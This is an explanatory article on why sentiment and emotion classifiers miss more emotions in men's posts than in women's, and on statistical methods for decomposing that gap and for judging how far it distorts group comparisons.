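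A researcher can avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly by averaging the nine models' errors on each post and running a single test that resamples authors. To test whether one model has a wider gap than another, the researcher should compare their gaps within each resample, because both models misclassify many of the same posts. With enough data, it also helps to split the authors at random before starting, explore one half, and test any promising findings on the other. Both halves still come from the same platform, so only data from elsewhere can show whether the gap is specific to that platform's users.

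## Why might errors differ between men's and women's posts?

The classifiers tested on TalkLife received only text, so women's and men's posts with the same mood tag must differ in some way that affects the classifiers' output. Men's posts may contain fewer signs of the author's feeling. Alternatively, they may contain just as many, but the classifiers may have learned to recognise women's ways of writing better. Better training could close the gap in the second case, but it can't help a classifier detect a feeling that the post doesn't express.

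### Do women state their feelings more plainly?

If women use plainer emotional words for the same feeling, their writing should contain more such words than men's, even when both label their own feelings identically. Word lists, trained models and human readers should then all do worse on men's texts, mostly by missing men's feelings rather than mistaking them for their opposite.

A word-list classifier easily detects praise such as "lovely" or "amazing" in a hotel review. A guest who writes "Already booked for next year" may be just as satisfied, but the classifier finds no positive word to count.

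*Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* (Park, Yaden and colleagues, 2016) found evidence that women do use more openly emotional words. The researchers used a program to sort the words in Facebook status updates into 1,281 topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together, and measured how much 52,401 women and men used each one. They reported the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The topic most typical of women included "excited", "tomorrow", "yay" and "soooo". Its *d* was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen woman would use it more than a randomly chosen man about two-thirds of the time. Most differences were far smaller, averaging 0.12.

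But Park and colleagues compared everything people wrote, not posts that expressed the same feeling. Women may write "excited" more often because they are excited more often. That would affect the base rate without making any one excited post easier to classify.

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and communicating one's feelings. *Gender differences in alexithymia* (Mendia, Zumeta Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) combined 120 studies of 88,721 people. Men scored higher overall (*d* = 0.22) and on difficulty describing feelings to others (*d* = 0.26). The largest difference was in externally oriented thinking, a tendency to attend to outside events rather than inner states (*d* = 0.49).

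A *d* of 0.26 is small, but it could still produce a noticeable error gap. A randomly chosen man would report more difficulty than a randomly chosen woman only about 57% of the time. Suppose, though, that a classifier detects the emotion in 80% of women's posts, and that detection depends entirely on how well authors describe their feelings. A difference of 0.26 standard deviations would then lower the detection rate for men to 72%. If this ability accounted for only a quarter of the variation in how detectable posts are, the rate for men would be 76%. Gaps of 4 to 8 points are large enough to matter, so the small effect sizes are not a reason to dismiss this explanation.

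Laboratory studies suggest that feeling and expression can differ by gender, but most of these studies concern faces and bodies. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, women showed more positive facial expressions than men while watching joyful videos but did not rate their own joy significantly higher. The *P* value for the ratings was 0.06, so women may also have felt somewhat more joy.

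Deng, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Gender Differences in Emotional Response*, recorded heart rates during videos chosen to provoke particular emotions. Men's heart rates fell more during videos that induced anger, amusement and pleasure, while women reported higher arousal. Men therefore appeared to respond more strongly by heart rate, but women by self-report. On TalkLife, a "Happy" tag may likewise reflect a different strength of feeling when a woman chooses it than when a man does. If women's tagged feelings were stronger, their posts could be easier to classify even if both genders were equally frank.

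Men do not always hold back their emotions more than women do. *The Rocky Road from Experience to Expression of Emotions* compared the anger and sadness that people felt about sexism with what they expressed, and found a larger difference for women in both emotions. Whatever makes men's posts harder to classify on TalkLife may therefore depend on the situation as well as the author's gender.

### Would more writing by men close the gap?

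Errors may have been more common for men on TalkLife because training data contains less emotional writing by men. A shortage of women's writing would have had the opposite effect. *Understanding the expression of loneliness on Twitter across age groups and genders* (Andy, Sherman and Guntuku, 2022) studied 6,202 people who had repeatedly used the words "alone" or "lonely" in tweets. A program that predicts gender from vocabulary classed 71% of them as women. A model trained on posts like these would learn mostly from women's writing about loneliness. If this caused the gap, training on men's texts should close it.

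In Thelwall's TripAdvisor experiments, women's reviews were easier to classify even when men had written all the training reviews. With 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels, the highest correlation between predicted and actual ratings for men's reviews (0.76) was below the lowest for women's (0.775), regardless of who had written the training reviews. The only exception came with 8,000 reviews covering all hotels, where a classifier trained only on men's reviews did slightly worse on women's reviews than a classifier trained on both did on men's.

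The gender of the reviewers in the training data mattered a little, but the amount of data mattered more. With training sets of equal size, training only on men's reviews gave the best results for men in 7 of 14 comparisons, and training only on women's reviews gave the best results for women in 10 of 14. But a classifier trained on 2,000 reviews by both genders always did better on men's reviews than one trained on 1,000 reviews by men.

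These classifiers counted words and short phrases, so we can't assume that a large language model would be affected by its training data in the same way.

Matching the training data to the author's gender also made little difference in Hovy (2015), *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*. Hovy compared a classifier trained on both genders with separate classifiers for women and men, using company reviews from five countries. Separate classifiers raised the average F1 score for sentiment only from 61.9 to 62.2 out of 100, and the score fell slightly in Britain and France. These scores combine women's and men's reviews, so they don't show whether the gap between the two groups changed.

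In *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky (2013) found that some words tend to be positive when women use them and negative when men do, or the reverse. For example, women more often used "weakness" in tweets like "Chocolate is my weakness!", while men more often used it for actual failings. This result seems to favour gender-specific training.

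Volkova and colleagues gave classifiers separate counts of words that were positive or negative in women's tweets and in men's. Accuracy at telling positive from negative English tweets rose from 71% to 73% with one classifier and from 77% to 78% with another. When they randomly shuffled which words belonged to which gender, accuracy was 70% and 76%, so the improvement did depend on real differences in usage. Thelwall describes their method as ignoring words whose sentiment differs by gender, and recommends it as the best way to use gender information. But the experiment added information about these words, so it doesn't show that ignoring them would help.

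It also doesn't explain why errors are more common for men. If a classifier learns only one meaning of "weakness", it will misread more posts by whichever gender uses the other meaning more often. Across many words, balanced training data should produce such mistakes for both genders. The mistakes would affect mainly men only if women had written most of the training texts, but in Thelwall's experiments men's reviews remained harder to classify even when men had written all the training texts.

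### Can annotators' mistakes explain it?

Readers of the enISEAR descriptions made more errors on men's texts, and a classifier could learn such errors from its training labels. But word lists such as VADER also did worse on men's texts, and they weren't trained on readers' labels of posts, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Annotators could still make an existing gap wider. Suppose lonely men often mention an unanswered message without saying how they feel. If annotators label these posts neutral, a model will learn to treat unanswered messages as neutral. Trained on the authors' own labels, the same model might learn to connect them with loneliness. The annotators' mistakes widen the gap only because lonely women and lonely men write differently. If their posts were alike, a model that sees only text could not treat them differently, however poor its training labels.

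The gap should therefore be narrower in models trained on self-labels. Comparing the tools that Smirnov and colleagues tested can't confirm this, because the tools differ in much more than their labels.

### Topic, length, sarcasm and the platform

Women and men may also write about different topics. On the company review site that Hovy used, men most often reviewed sellers of computers and accessories, while women most often reviewed pet suppliers. *Emotions under Discussion* found that female Wikipedia editors expressed more positive emotion than male editors on discussion pages, but cited evidence that the difference disappears after controlling for topic. If topic caused the error gap, the gap should disappear among posts on the same topic.

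Some topics could mislead a classifier directly. The topics that Park and colleagues found to be more typical of men included one containing "battle", "fight", "war" and "defeat" (*d* = 0.46), one containing "kill" and "murder" (0.34), and one about video games (0.41). A man looking forward to an evening of gaming might write "Ready to destroy everyone tonight" and tag it "Excited", but a classifier that reads the words literally would label the post negative. Swearing was also more typical of men (0.45), and a classifier could make the same mistake with "holy shit, we won".

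Broad differences in topic can't fully explain the gap in reviews, because Thelwall found it even among hotels with the same star rating. Men and women may still comment on different aspects of the same hotel. Research that Thelwall cites suggests that men tend to discuss the features of objects, while women more often refer to psychological and social matters. A remark about friendly staff may express satisfaction more plainly than one about parking.

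Tools are more likely to miss the emotion in a short post because it has fewer words that could reveal a feeling. If one word in 20 is on a tool's word list, and the words occur independently, a 10-word post has a 60% chance of containing none of them and a 20-word post has a 36% chance. If men write shorter posts, tools would therefore miss more of their emotions. Park and colleagues cite earlier research that links longer sentences to women, but longer sentences don't necessarily mean longer posts, and Smirnov and colleagues don't report the average length of posts by women and men.

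People more often use positive words sarcastically to complain than negative words to express delight, so sarcasm should mainly cause errors on negative posts. But the TalkLife classifiers also mislabelled men's positive posts as negative at a higher rate than women's. Sarcasm could therefore explain only part of the gap, even if men were more sarcastic, which the TalkLife study did not measure.

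Platform norms could change any of these influences. People on TalkLife write to others who came to discuss their feelings, whereas a Facebook update may reach colleagues and relatives. If men are more guarded around people who know them, the gap should be wider on Facebook. Testing this would require posts from both platforms with self-labels and recorded gender.

### Which causes fit the pattern across moods?

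An explanation should also account for why the average bias attribution factor differs between moods. On TalkLife, it ranged from about 4% for "Annoyed" to 24% for "Excited". It was also small for "Frustrated" and large for "Lonely".

Differences in how explicitly men and women express emotion fit the results for these four moods quite well. *Investigating latent mean differences in achievement emotions among Chinese secondary EFL learners* cites a meta-analysis of children in which boys expressed more anger than girls, while girls expressed more positive emotion, anxiety and sadness. If adults follow the same pattern, men's irritation should be easy to detect and their excitement and loneliness harder. Other moods fit less well, including "Furious", which had the second-highest factor. "Sad" and "Loving" had below-average factors, although we might expect men to be guarded about both.

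How often women and men feel an emotion doesn't explain the pattern either. According to *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, men report slightly more anger and loneliness than women, with standardised differences of 0.07 to 0.11. A training set that reflected these frequencies would not be particularly short of lonely men, yet the gap is small for "Angry" and large for "Lonely".

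The evidence on whether men express loneliness indirectly is ambiguous. Andy and colleagues compared people who tweeted about loneliness with others of the same gender. Topics about feelings such as sadness and fear stood out among the lonely women, while annoyance with people, illness and mistrust in relationships stood out among the lonely men. But this difference mostly disappears within age groups. Among people aged 18 to 22, a topic containing "feel", "happy", "sad" and "cry" was more strongly associated with loneliness in men (*d* = 0.43) than in women (0.25).

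Their method also guessed gender from the words people used, so it is poorly suited to studying how women's and men's words differ. Words typical of the lonely men, such as "hate" and "stupid", are plainly negative. A classifier that saw them would probably get the sentiment right, so these words can't explain why it misses loneliness on TalkLife.

Topic could plausibly explain the difference in errors for "Excited" if men's excited posts are more often about games, sport or other contests, where hostile words are common. It does little to explain the difference for "Lonely".

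Part of the pattern may come from the measure. The bias attribution factor is based on the ratio of the detection rates for women and men, so the same gap produces a larger factor when a mood is hard to detect in everyone. A five-point gap gives a factor of about 7% if a classifier detects 80% of women's posts and 75% of men's, but about 14% if it detects 40% and 35%. Researchers should check how much of the difference between excitement and annoyance remains in percentage points before looking for a psychological reason for it.

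### An experiment that could separate the causes

No study so far separates these causes, because each study varies either the texts or the training but never both under controlled conditions. A suitable experiment would begin by asking women and men to write short posts about times they felt a given emotion. Specifying the emotion would avoid relying on a mood tag, and a rating of its strength would show whether women's and men's feelings were comparable.

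The researchers would randomly assign each author to choose a topic freely or write about a set topic at a set length. They would also randomly assign authors to write as they normally would or to say outright how they felt. Separately, they would train four copies of one model on equal numbers of posts, two on women's posts and two on men's. For each gender, one copy would be trained on self-labels and the other on readers' labels. All four would then classify every new post.

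| Main cause of the gap | Change that should narrow it most |
|---|---|
| Men state feelings less plainly | Authors say outright how they felt |
| Women and men choose different topics or lengths | Authors write about a set topic at a set length |
| Models see too little writing by men | The model learns from men's posts instead of women's |
| Annotators misread men's posts | The model learns from self-labels instead of readers' labels |

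Several changes might each narrow the gap a little, which would mean that several causes contribute. Testing changes together could also show whether one cause adds to another. If self-labels narrowed the gap only when authors wrote in their normal way, annotators would be adding to a difference in explicitness, as in the example of the unanswered messages.

The experiment would need many authors, because detecting a change in a gap takes more data than detecting the gap. Suppose the error rates are 20% for women and 25% for men. With one post per author, a study needs about 1,100 posts per gender for an 80% chance of finding this gap at the 5% level. Showing that an instruction eliminates the gap takes about 2,100 posts per gender with the instruction and another 2,100 without it. Showing that the instruction halves the gap takes about 8,500 per gender in each condition. Testing changes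 to the training requires fewer posts, because all four models classify the same posts.

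## How much of the gap is due to gender and how much to other differences between posts?

If several differences between women's and men's posts contribute to an error gap, statistical methods can estimate how much of the gap is associated with each measured difference, such as post length. The remainder is associated with everything researchers haven't measured, so it can't be equated with the effect of gender.

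Smirnov and colleagues did not adjust for length or topic, so we don't know how much of the TalkLife gap either of them accounts for. The worked examples here use invented numbers.

### Dividing a gap by post length

Suppose a classifier looks for sadness in posts that are all truly sad, and it misses more of the short ones:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Short posts as a share of all posts | 40% | 60% |
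| Error rate on short posts | 30% | 32% |
| Error rate on long posts | 15% | 17% |
| Overall error rate | 21% | 26% |

To find how much of the 5-point gap length accounts for, we keep women's error rate at each length but give women men's mix of lengths. Women's overall error rate rises from 21% to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 24%, so length accounts for 3 points. The other 2 points, from 24% to men's 26%, come from the higher error rate on men's posts of the same length.

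The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 for comparing rates, such as death rates, between populations with different characteristics. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version that uses regression to study differences in wages. Many researchers now call it the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, 2025) object that the combined name can mislead, because the methods coincide only under special conditions. Our example meets those conditions because the outcome is yes or no (error or no error) and the explanatory variable is categorical (short or long).

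A characteristic can predict errors well and still explain none of the gap. Short posts here have about twice the error rate of long ones, but length would account for 0 points of the gap if short posts made up the same share of women's and men's posts. Similarly, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* notes that race may predict who is poor without explaining why the poverty rate differs between two years.

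Economists call the 2 points that remain between men's and women's posts of similar length the "unexplained" part. *Decomposing mental health inequities* notes that this part includes the effects of unobserved factors. For example, if men's short posts contained more slang than women's, the 2 points would include the effect of slang.

### The answer can depend on the reference group

In this example it doesn't matter whose error rates we hold fixed, because short posts have an error rate 15 points higher than long posts for both genders. Now change men's error rates to 35% on short posts and 12.5% on long ones. Their overall error rate is still 26%, but the gap divides differently:

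| Error rates held fixed | Points due to length | Points within lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 3 | 2 |
| Men's | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 3.75 | 1.25 |

Short posts now have a higher error rate than long ones by 22.5 points for men and 15 for women, so the 20-point difference in the share of short posts explains more of the gap when calculated with men's error rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska explain that Kitagawa's two-part formula uses the average of the men's and women's rates. Kitagawa also offered a three-part version, which here attributes 3 points of the gap to length, 0.5 to differences in error rates within lengths and 1.5 to the interaction between the two. The interaction arises because a larger share of men's posts are short, and the classifier makes more errors on men's short posts than on women's.

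The choice of reference can change the direction of the result. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied deaths among intensive-care patients. In one group with raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 points higher for men. Differences in patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to men's death rate when women were the reference, but lowered it by 0.7 points when men were, although the second estimate was not significantly different from zero. Averaging the two estimates would give 0.7 points and hide the disagreement, so Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both.

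More flexible models did not solve the problem. The researchers split the gap into parts within each of 139 subsets of the patients. At least one part changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained neural network. Most of these reversals could have been due to chance, but 19 of the neural network's were significant at the 5% level.

Stating the parts of the gap as percentages can also mislead. If differences in post length added 3 points to men's error rate relative to women's, but men's error rate was 1 point lower among posts of the same length, the total gap would be 2 points and length would "explain" 150% of it.

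### Logistic regression

Real posts differ in many ways at once. A logistic regression can include several of them:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × man + *c* × short + *d* × gaming

As in the model for repeated authors, *p* is the probability of an error, and each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an error on men's and women's posts of the same length and topic.

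Odds ratios are a poor way to judge how much of the gap length explains. Suppose half of each gender's posts are short, women's error rates are 50% on short posts and 10% on long ones, and the odds of an error are twice as high for men at either length. Men's error rates are then 67% and 18%. Overall, the rates are 30% for women and 42% for men, an odds ratio of about 1.7. Adding length to the model raises the ratio to 2, as if differences in length had been offsetting part of the gap, even though women and men write the same mix of lengths. Keiding and Clayton describe this as the difference between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios.

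The gap in percentage points doesn't have this problem. In the example it is 12.4 points whether or not the model includes length. To calculate it from a regression, the researcher predicts each post's probability of error twice, once as if a man had written it and once as if a woman had, with everything else unchanged. The average difference between the two predictions is the average marginal effect of gender.

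The average marginal effect depends on which posts it is averaged over, just as the earlier result depended on the choice of reference. With men's error rates at 35% and 12.5%, and equal numbers of posts by women and men, the effect is 2 points averaged over men's posts, 0.5 over women's and 1.25 over all posts. The model can recover these figures only if it lets the effect of length differ by gender, which the equation above does not.

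*Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* (2022) distinguishes two sources of error in linear adjustment. A larger sample reduces the error from limited data, but not the error from ignoring curved relationships and interactions. Less adjustment is needed when the two groups have similar characteristics.

### Matching, reweighting and posts that have no counterpart

Matching avoids having to specify how length affects errors. The researcher pairs each man's post with a woman's post that has the same mood tag and topic and a similar length, then compares the error rates. Posts without a match are excluded, so the result applies only to the kinds of post that both genders write.

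Reweighting keeps all the posts but counts some more than others. In the first example, women's posts have the same mix of lengths as men's if each short post by a woman gets a weight of 60/40 = 1.5 and each long one gets a weight of 40/60 = 0.67. Women's weighted error rate is then 24%, which leaves the same 2-point gap as before.

Both methods become unreliable when women's and men's posts barely overlap. Suppose 30% of men's posts are about gaming but only one of women's 1,000 posts is. That post gets a weight of 300, so misclassifying it raises women's weighted error rate by 30 percentage points. The effective sample size is then 11 posts instead of 1,000, using a standard formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

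A regression on the same data would produce a precise-looking estimate, but it would have to extrapolate the error rate on women's gaming posts from their posts on other topics. Pfohl and colleagues describe a method that gives the most weight to the kinds of post that both groups write and none to those that only one group writes. The resulting estimate is more stable but excludes the gaming posts, where most of men's extra errors might occur.

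### Adjusted means in a study of AI-text detectors

An adjusted group mean is the average a model predicts for a group when other characteristics are held the same for everyone. If short and long posts count equally in the first example, the adjusted error rates are 22.5% for women and 24.5% for men.

Li and Wan used this approach to test whether the accuracy of ten AI-text detectors depended on the author's sex, English proficiency, academic field or language environment. They collected essays by 2,569 people, most of them English learners. They then had 12 language models write essays imitating these people, so only one text in 13 had a human author. They averaged each detector's accuracy for every combination of characteristics and fitted a regression that gave more weight to combinations with more texts.

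Before adjustment, accuracy differed significantly between the sexes for nine of the ten detectors, by at most about 1.2 points. After adjustment for proficiency and the other characteristics, none of the differences was significant. The two tests also treat uncertainty differently, so the loss of significance doesn't show that these characteristics explained the differences. The unadjusted test divides the variation between group averages by the number of individual texts, which makes small differences look far too certain. For one detector, a difference of 0.5 points has a *t* of 33, but treating each text as one independent observation gives a *t* of only about 1.3, so there was little evidence of a difference to explain.

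Li and Wan also tried matching, keeping only the combinations of characteristics that included both sexes. Every combination did, so they kept all the texts and got the same results as without adjustment. This kind of matching does not make the characteristics equally common in both groups.

In their data, the 73 native speakers were the only people in their proficiency category and also the only people in their language environment. No regression or other adjustment can therefore separate the effect of that category on a detector's accuracy from the effect of that environment.

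### Dividing the gap among several characteristics

If length and topic both affect the error rate, how much of the gap we attribute to each can depend on which we adjust for first. Suppose switching women's posts to men's mix of lengths adds 3 points to the error rate, and then switching topics adds 0.5. If we switch topics first, that adds 2 points and switching lengths then adds 1.5, for the same total of 3.5.

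The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages over all possible orders. Here it assigns 2.25 points to length and 1.25 to topic. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, applies the same principle to the choice of reference group. With only two parts, this averages the results from the two reference choices, as in Kitagawa's formula. Koh also cites earlier work that used Shapley values to divide differences in a model's performance.

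Switching one characteristic at a time requires hypothetical posts, such as ones with men's lengths and women's topics. The data do not determine which lengths go with which topics in these posts. Koh decides this by pairing members of the two groups so that each switch changes their characteristics as little as possible. This is a reasonable convention, but other pairings could give different answers, and some of the hypothetical posts may be unlike anything people write.

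Other flexible methods can misattribute the gap even in simple cases. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, examined two popular methods that split a model's predictions into a contribution from each characteristic. Even if post length affected errors in the same way for women and men, and men simply wrote shorter posts, these methods could report that length affected the two genders differently.

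### Should we adjust for length at all?

Length could be part of the route by which gender affects errors, which makes it a mediator. Alternatively, the men in the sample might happen to be younger than the women, and younger people might write shorter posts. Age would then be a confounder, a separate difference between the two groups that also affects errors:

```
Length as a mediator:       gender  →  length  →  error

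Age as a confounder:        gender ··· age  →  length  →  error
```

The dotted line means that gender and age are correlated in this sample without either causing the other. Both diagrams fit the first example equally well, and length accounts for 3 points in each. If length is a mediator, subtracting the 3 points removes part of what we wanted to measure. If age is the confounder, the researcher should adjust for age, since adjusting for length would miss any other effects of age, such as slang.

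Each adjustment therefore answers a different question:

| Question | Adjust for | Answer in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier miss a larger share of men's sad posts? | Nothing | Yes, by 5 points |
| Does it do so among posts of the same length? | Length | Yes, by 2 points |
| Would it do so if the women and men were the same age? | Age | Unknown without data on age |

A support service needs the raw gap to find out whether it is overlooking men, but the adjusted gap is more useful to a developer looking for the source of the errors.

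If a classifier is deterministic and sees only the text, adjusting for everything in the text and for the writer's mood will always reduce the gap to zero, even if the classifier makes far more errors on men's posts. It gives identical posts the same label, so if their writers were in the same mood, it is either right about both or wrong about both. An adjusted gap close to zero may therefore only mean that the researcher has adjusted for the features that cause the gap.

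Neither the raw nor the adjusted gap shows that gender causes errors. The raw gap may come from a confounder such as age, and the adjusted gap may come from anything the researcher didn't measure. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) offers a causal reading based on changing the explanatory variable rather than someone's gender. On this reading, the 3 points estimate how much the gap would narrow if a platform got men to write long posts as often as women do. This estimate holds only if length itself makes posts easier to classify. If men padded their posts to reach a minimum length, the errors might remain.

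### Why the best possible classifier can still miss more men

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when unequal performance is to be expected even from an ideal model. One of their cases, presentation shift, closely resembles the situation on TalkLife. Women and men are equally likely to be in a given state, but they put it into words differently:

```
true mood  →  text of the post  →  classifier's label
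                     ↑
      influences that differ between women and men
```

Imagine 1,000 posts by women and 1,000 by men, half of them sad in each case. Some are plainly sad, some plainly not, and others ambiguous:

| | Plainly sad | Ambiguous | Plainly not sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's 500 sad posts | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Men's 500 sad posts | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Women's 500 other posts | 0 | 250 | 250 |
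| Men's 500 other posts | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Most ambiguous posts are not sad, whether written by women or men, so a classifier makes the fewest errors by labeling them all "not sad". It then misses 20% of women's sad posts and 40% of men's, a gap of 20 points. Adding the author's gender as an input would not reduce the errors for either group, because "not sad" would still be the more likely label for both.

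If men's posts were also less often sad than women's, the base rates would differ, and Pfohl and colleagues would call this a complex shift. In that case too, even the best possible model might have different error rates for women and men.

### What a weighted evaluation adds

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the raw one. They weight everyone's posts so that a characteristic, which can be the true label, the text or the classifier's score, has the same distribution as in one group's posts. They then compare that group's error rate with the weighted average error rate for everyone.

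In the example, the classifier is wrong about 20% of men's posts and 15% of posts overall, a gap of 5 points. If we reweight all the posts to match men's mix of plain and ambiguous posts, the overall error rate rises to 16.9%. So 1.9 points of the gap arise because men write more ambiguous posts. The other 3.1 arise because an ambiguous post is more likely to be sad if a man wrote it (44%) than if a woman did (29%). Reweighting by true mood would leave the gap unchanged, since women and men are sad equally often.

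The weighted comparison shows whether women and men who write similar texts differ in mood, which a raw gap can't show. If they do, a classifier given the author's gender could estimate the probability of sadness more accurately, even if its final labels stayed the same, as they do here.

The weights in this method are also less extreme than those in the gaming example, because each post's weight is proportional to the probability that a man wrote a post like it, which can't exceed 1. But the weighted average includes men's posts, so on a topic that only men write about, the method compares men's posts with themselves and finds no difference.

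A badly trained classifier can also show no gap between women and men once we adjust for the text. Suppose it misreads gaming slang, men use more of it, and a post containing it is equally likely to be sad whoever wrote it. The adjustment removes the gap, although better training might fix the errors. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate errors due to poor fit from those that even the best model would make. They tested it on simulated data and census records. Applying it to posts would be harder, because a researcher must first decide which texts count as similar.

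### No defect in the model, but harm to its users

On one reading of this analysis, an error gap may not be a defect in the classifier. If men's posts contain less evidence of how their authors feel, even a well-built classifier could miss more of men's emotions than women's.

The TalkLife results don't establish this. Nobody has shown that any of the tested classifiers is close to the best possible, and the word lists surely are not. We would expect a gap in every tool if men's posts contained less evidence, but a weakness shared by all the tools could also produce one. A developer could investigate by training increasingly accurate models on self-labelled posts. If the gap shrank along with the overall error rate, that would point to avoidable mistakes. If the gap levelled off, that would be more consistent with missing evidence, though a better model might still narrow it.

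The other reading is that users are harmed whatever the cause. In the example, a support service would overlook 200 of the men's 500 sad posts and 100 of the women's. An optimal classifier doesn't make this any better for a man who gets no response. Pfohl and colleagues themselves say that fairness depends on what happens when people use a model, not only on the model.

The two readings are compatible, because "best" in the example means making the fewest errors, and a support service may care more about some errors than others. If it flagged every ambiguous post, it would miss no sad posts by either gender, so the error gap would be zero. It would wrongly flag 500 posts that were not sad, instead of missing 300 that were. That is better if overlooking a sad post is more than about 1.7 times as bad as checking on someone who is fine.

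## How far can the gap distort comparisons between groups, and can it be corrected?

A researcher who counts sad posts can tolerate a classifier that misses some of them, as long as it misses the same share in every group. But if it detects 70% of women's sad posts and 65% of men's, the gap will make women look sadder than men even when both are sad equally often.

### The bias attribution factor

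Smirnov and colleagues use the bias attribution factor to measure how large this false difference would be. Suppose a share *f* of women's posts and the same share of men's posts express an emotion. If the classifier's error rate is *e* for women and *e* + *D* for men, it detects the emotion in *f*(1 − *e*) of women's posts and *f*(1 − *e* − *D*) of men's. The factor is the relative difference between the two:

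factor = *f*(1 − *e*) / [*f*(1 − *e* − *D*)] − 1 = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* − *D*) − 1

The share *f* cancels out, so the distortion is the same for common and rare emotions. If the error rate is 30% for women and 35% for men, the distortion is 0.70 / 0.65 − 1, or 7.7%. A researcher would report that women express the emotion 7.7% more often than men, even though both express it equally often.

On TalkLife, the factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, and reached about 50%. A classifier that detected 60% of women's posts and 40% of men's would have a factor of 50%. The averages over all models were lower:

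| Emotion | Average factor for each mood tag |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Excited 23.7%, Happy 9.7% |
| Affection | Supportive 13.8%, Caring 13.3%, Loving 7.4% |
| Sadness | Lonely 15.5%, Sad 8.6% |
| Fear | Anxious 12.4%, Nervous 12.1%, Worried 11.7%, Afraid 9.1%, Stressed 8.5% |
| Anger | Furious 16.6%, Angry 5.3%, Frustrated 4.1%, Annoyed 3.8% |

For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite three changes that earlier research found on social media. Anxiety rose by 20% after the election of Spain's prime minister, sadness rose by 40% in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died, and anger rose by 80% in Germany after the Hanau shootings. A factor of 10% is large relative to the first of these changes, but it compares an all-female group with an all-male one, whereas both women and men were posting before and after each event.

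### Groups that contain both women and men

If men write a share *m* of a group's emotional posts, the classifier detects a share 1 − *e* − *mD* of them. For two groups in which men write shares *m*₁ and *m*₂, the false difference is

(1 − *e* − *m*₁*D*) / (1 − *e* − *m*₂*D*) − 1

With the same error rates as before, and 40% men in one group and 60% in the other, the distortion is only 0.68 / 0.67 − 1, or 1.5%. This is close to the original factor of 7.7% multiplied by the difference in the share of men, 0.2.

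The gap is therefore unlikely to explain the changes in emotion measured around any of the three events. The average factor for "Anxious" is 12.4%, so with a typical tool, anxiety would appear to rise by that much if every author had been a man before the Spanish election and a woman afterwards. Even with a factor of 50%, men's share of the posts would have to fall from 80% to 36% to produce a false increase of 20%. Smirnov and colleagues warn that a change in how active women and men are online can look like a change in emotion. This is a serious concern for a study reporting a change of 2% or 3%, but much less so for one reporting 40%.

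Researchers can remove the effect of a changing gender mix without correcting the classifier. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly survey of how people felt. Men had posted 63.9% of the tweets that had data on the author's gender. To keep men from dominating the results, the researchers calculated the share of tweets expressing each emotion separately for women and men, then averaged the two.

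Suppose 20% of both women's and men's posts are sad, and the classifier detects 70% of women's sad posts and 65% of men's. If men's share of posts fell from 60% to 40%, the share of posts classified as sad would rise from 13.4% to 13.6%, even though people were no sadder. Giving women's 14% and men's 13% equal weight would keep the estimate at 13.5%. In Garcia and colleagues' data, the match with the survey was similar without this adjustment, perhaps because the gender mix changed little from week to week. The adjustment also doesn't correct comparisons between women and men, because the estimates for the two groups would still be 14% and 13% when both should be 20%.

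A comparison can still be unfair when every sample has equal numbers of women and men. Thelwall raises the case of two products that appeal differently to women and men. Suppose 40% of women and 60% of men like product A, the reverse is true of product B, and women write half the reviews of each. Both products please half their reviewers, but the classifier finds praise in 33.5% of the reviews of A and 34% of the reviews of B, the same 1.5% relative difference as before. The difference arises because men write 60% of the favourable reviews of A and 40% of those of B.

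### False alarms can shrink, enlarge or reverse the difference

The bias attribution factor covers only missed emotions. A real count also includes posts that the classifier flags by mistake. If 20% of each gender's posts are sad and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 14 + 8 = 22% of women's posts and 13 + 8 = 21% of men's. The relative difference is then 4.8% instead of 7.7%. The result changes a great deal if the false positive rates differ:

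| False positive rate, women | False positive rate, men | Women's posts flagged | Men's posts flagged | False difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 4.8% |
| 12% | 10% | 23.6% | 21.0% | 12.4% |
| 8% | 10% | 20.4% | 21.0% | −2.9% |

False positives matter most for rare emotions. If only 5% of posts are sad, a 5-point gap between women and men in the share of sad posts missed produces a false difference of 2.0% when both false positive rates are 10%. Raising women's false positive rate to 11% increases the false difference to 9.4%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case from content moderation. When 0.1% of items break the rules, a tool that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will overstate how common violations are by about 90%.

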